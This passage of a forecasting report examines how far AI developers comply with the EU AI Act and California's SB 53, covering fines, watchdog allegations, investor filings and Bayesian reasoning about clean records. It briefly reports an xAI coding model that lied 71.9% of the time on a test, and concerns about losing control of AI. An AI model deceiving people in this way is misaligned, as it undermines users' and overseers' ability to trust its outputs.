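The deadline matters even more. If the Commission had until the end of 2036 to collect, and the chance of a failed appeal by then were 75%, the chance of collecting a fine would be 23%. Most of the gap between the chance that the Commission announces a fine and the chance that it collects one by 2030 is therefore due to delay.

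The forecast also depends on the definition of a fine. Suppose the question also counted civil penalties in the United States, and there were a 30% chance that OpenAI agreed to pay California one by the end of 2028. Companies usually pay settlements on time, so the chance of final payment by 2030 might be 28.5%. If this case and the earlier one were independent, the chance that at least one government had collected would be about 33%.

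### What developers have done so far

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. It is easy to check whether a company has signed, but a signature is weak evidence of what happens inside the company.

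Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites an international report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to that report, it is uncertain how well the frameworks work. Incident reports will be harder to count by company because California's public summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that rating against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for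 long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not. But according to Gallagher, the company has no robust way to test for that ability, which makes its defence hard to check.

The second allegation, from September, is stronger because anyone can check it. Forlini reported that OpenAI published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra and had assessed the models under an older policy that does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. Neither allegation has led to a reported penalty.

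Gallagher's article describes similar disputes at other companies, though it relies on the Midas Project's research and so presents the accuser's side. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. In August 2025, a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google released an updated model in February 2026 without publishing new risk evaluations. It said that the earlier ones applied and that it had done further checks.

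Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It could therefore comply fully with SB 53 while doing less for safety than it once promised, so forecasters estimating whether a company will comply also have to consider how little it promises.

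Regulators may not have much better information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even a developer may not know whether it is complying. The complaint notes that OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later.

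### What companies tell investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares in October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These risks include an open inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and possible liability for what Anthropic's AI agents do (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

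SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that inquiries into sexualised images made with its AI products could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* also warns that other governments could freeze its assets, as Brazil did in the dispute with X.

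Lists like these are poor evidence of what a company expects, because companies include remote risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits and rarely attach probabilities. The money a company sets aside is better evidence, because it covers losses the company considers probable. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. But that total also covers other legal claims, so it doesn't show how large a fine the company expects.

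### Why fines are a poor guide to conduct

A clean record may only mean that nobody looked. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is breaking a rule about its internal tests. A breach has a 10% chance of leading to a fine within two years, and regulators never fine companies that obey. After two years without a fine, the chance that the developer is breaking the rule is still 37.5%:

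0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.375

If a breach had a 90% chance of leading to a fine, as it might when a required public document is missing, two years without a fine would lower the estimated probability of a breach to about 6%. The absence of fines is therefore good evidence that a developer is meeting its public duties, but very weak evidence about what happens inside its laboratory.

The total of announced fines is also a flawed predictor of compliance because it rises with a company's turnover and the number of regulators pursuing the company, and it reflects conduct from years earlier. When a company has paid only a small share of its fines, the main reason is usually pending appeals, so the low share is weak evidence of how the company behaves now.

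Courts can also change conduct without a fine. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and no penalties. If the groups won, the companies might have to change how they test models, but total fines would stay the same.

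### Better predictors

The best predictor of whether developers will comply with a law is probably how burdensome it is. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the state AI laws that passed are modest and mirror what the industry already does, while stricter bills failed. Developers will probably publish most of the documents these laws require, so breaches are more likely where compliance would delay a release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

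Publishing a risk tier takes little effort, but each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards, so complying could be much more burdensome. OpenAI's missing tiers may therefore not be a counterexample. A lawsuit can also reveal that a rule is burdensome. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law on disclosing training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).

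Access to a market is a strong incentive to comply for a company that already earns a lot there. X obeyed Brazil's court within weeks of losing its users in the country. Market access is a weaker predictor of compliance with rules on internal tests, because regulators are less likely to discover violations.

Customers' demands could make AI developers more or less likely to comply. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Nolan reported that the company warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the dispute. Customers may therefore avoid a company that is in a dispute with the government, even when the dispute arose from a safety commitment. Their demands predict compliance better when contracts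 require specific safety measures.

Staff complaints can give early warning of breaches that outsiders can't see. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, and the EU has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). But staff complaints may increase because employees feel safer speaking up, even if conduct hasn't worsened.

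A company's political protection is a better guide to whether it will be fined than to how it will behave. President Trump has objected to European fines on American companies, which might make the Commission more cautious, although it fined Google in July 2026. Anthropic has less protection at home. It warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of it the next month. A forecaster who judged conduct by penalties alone could therefore mistake a political dispute for a breach, or wrongly trust a company that regulators had left alone because of its political allies.
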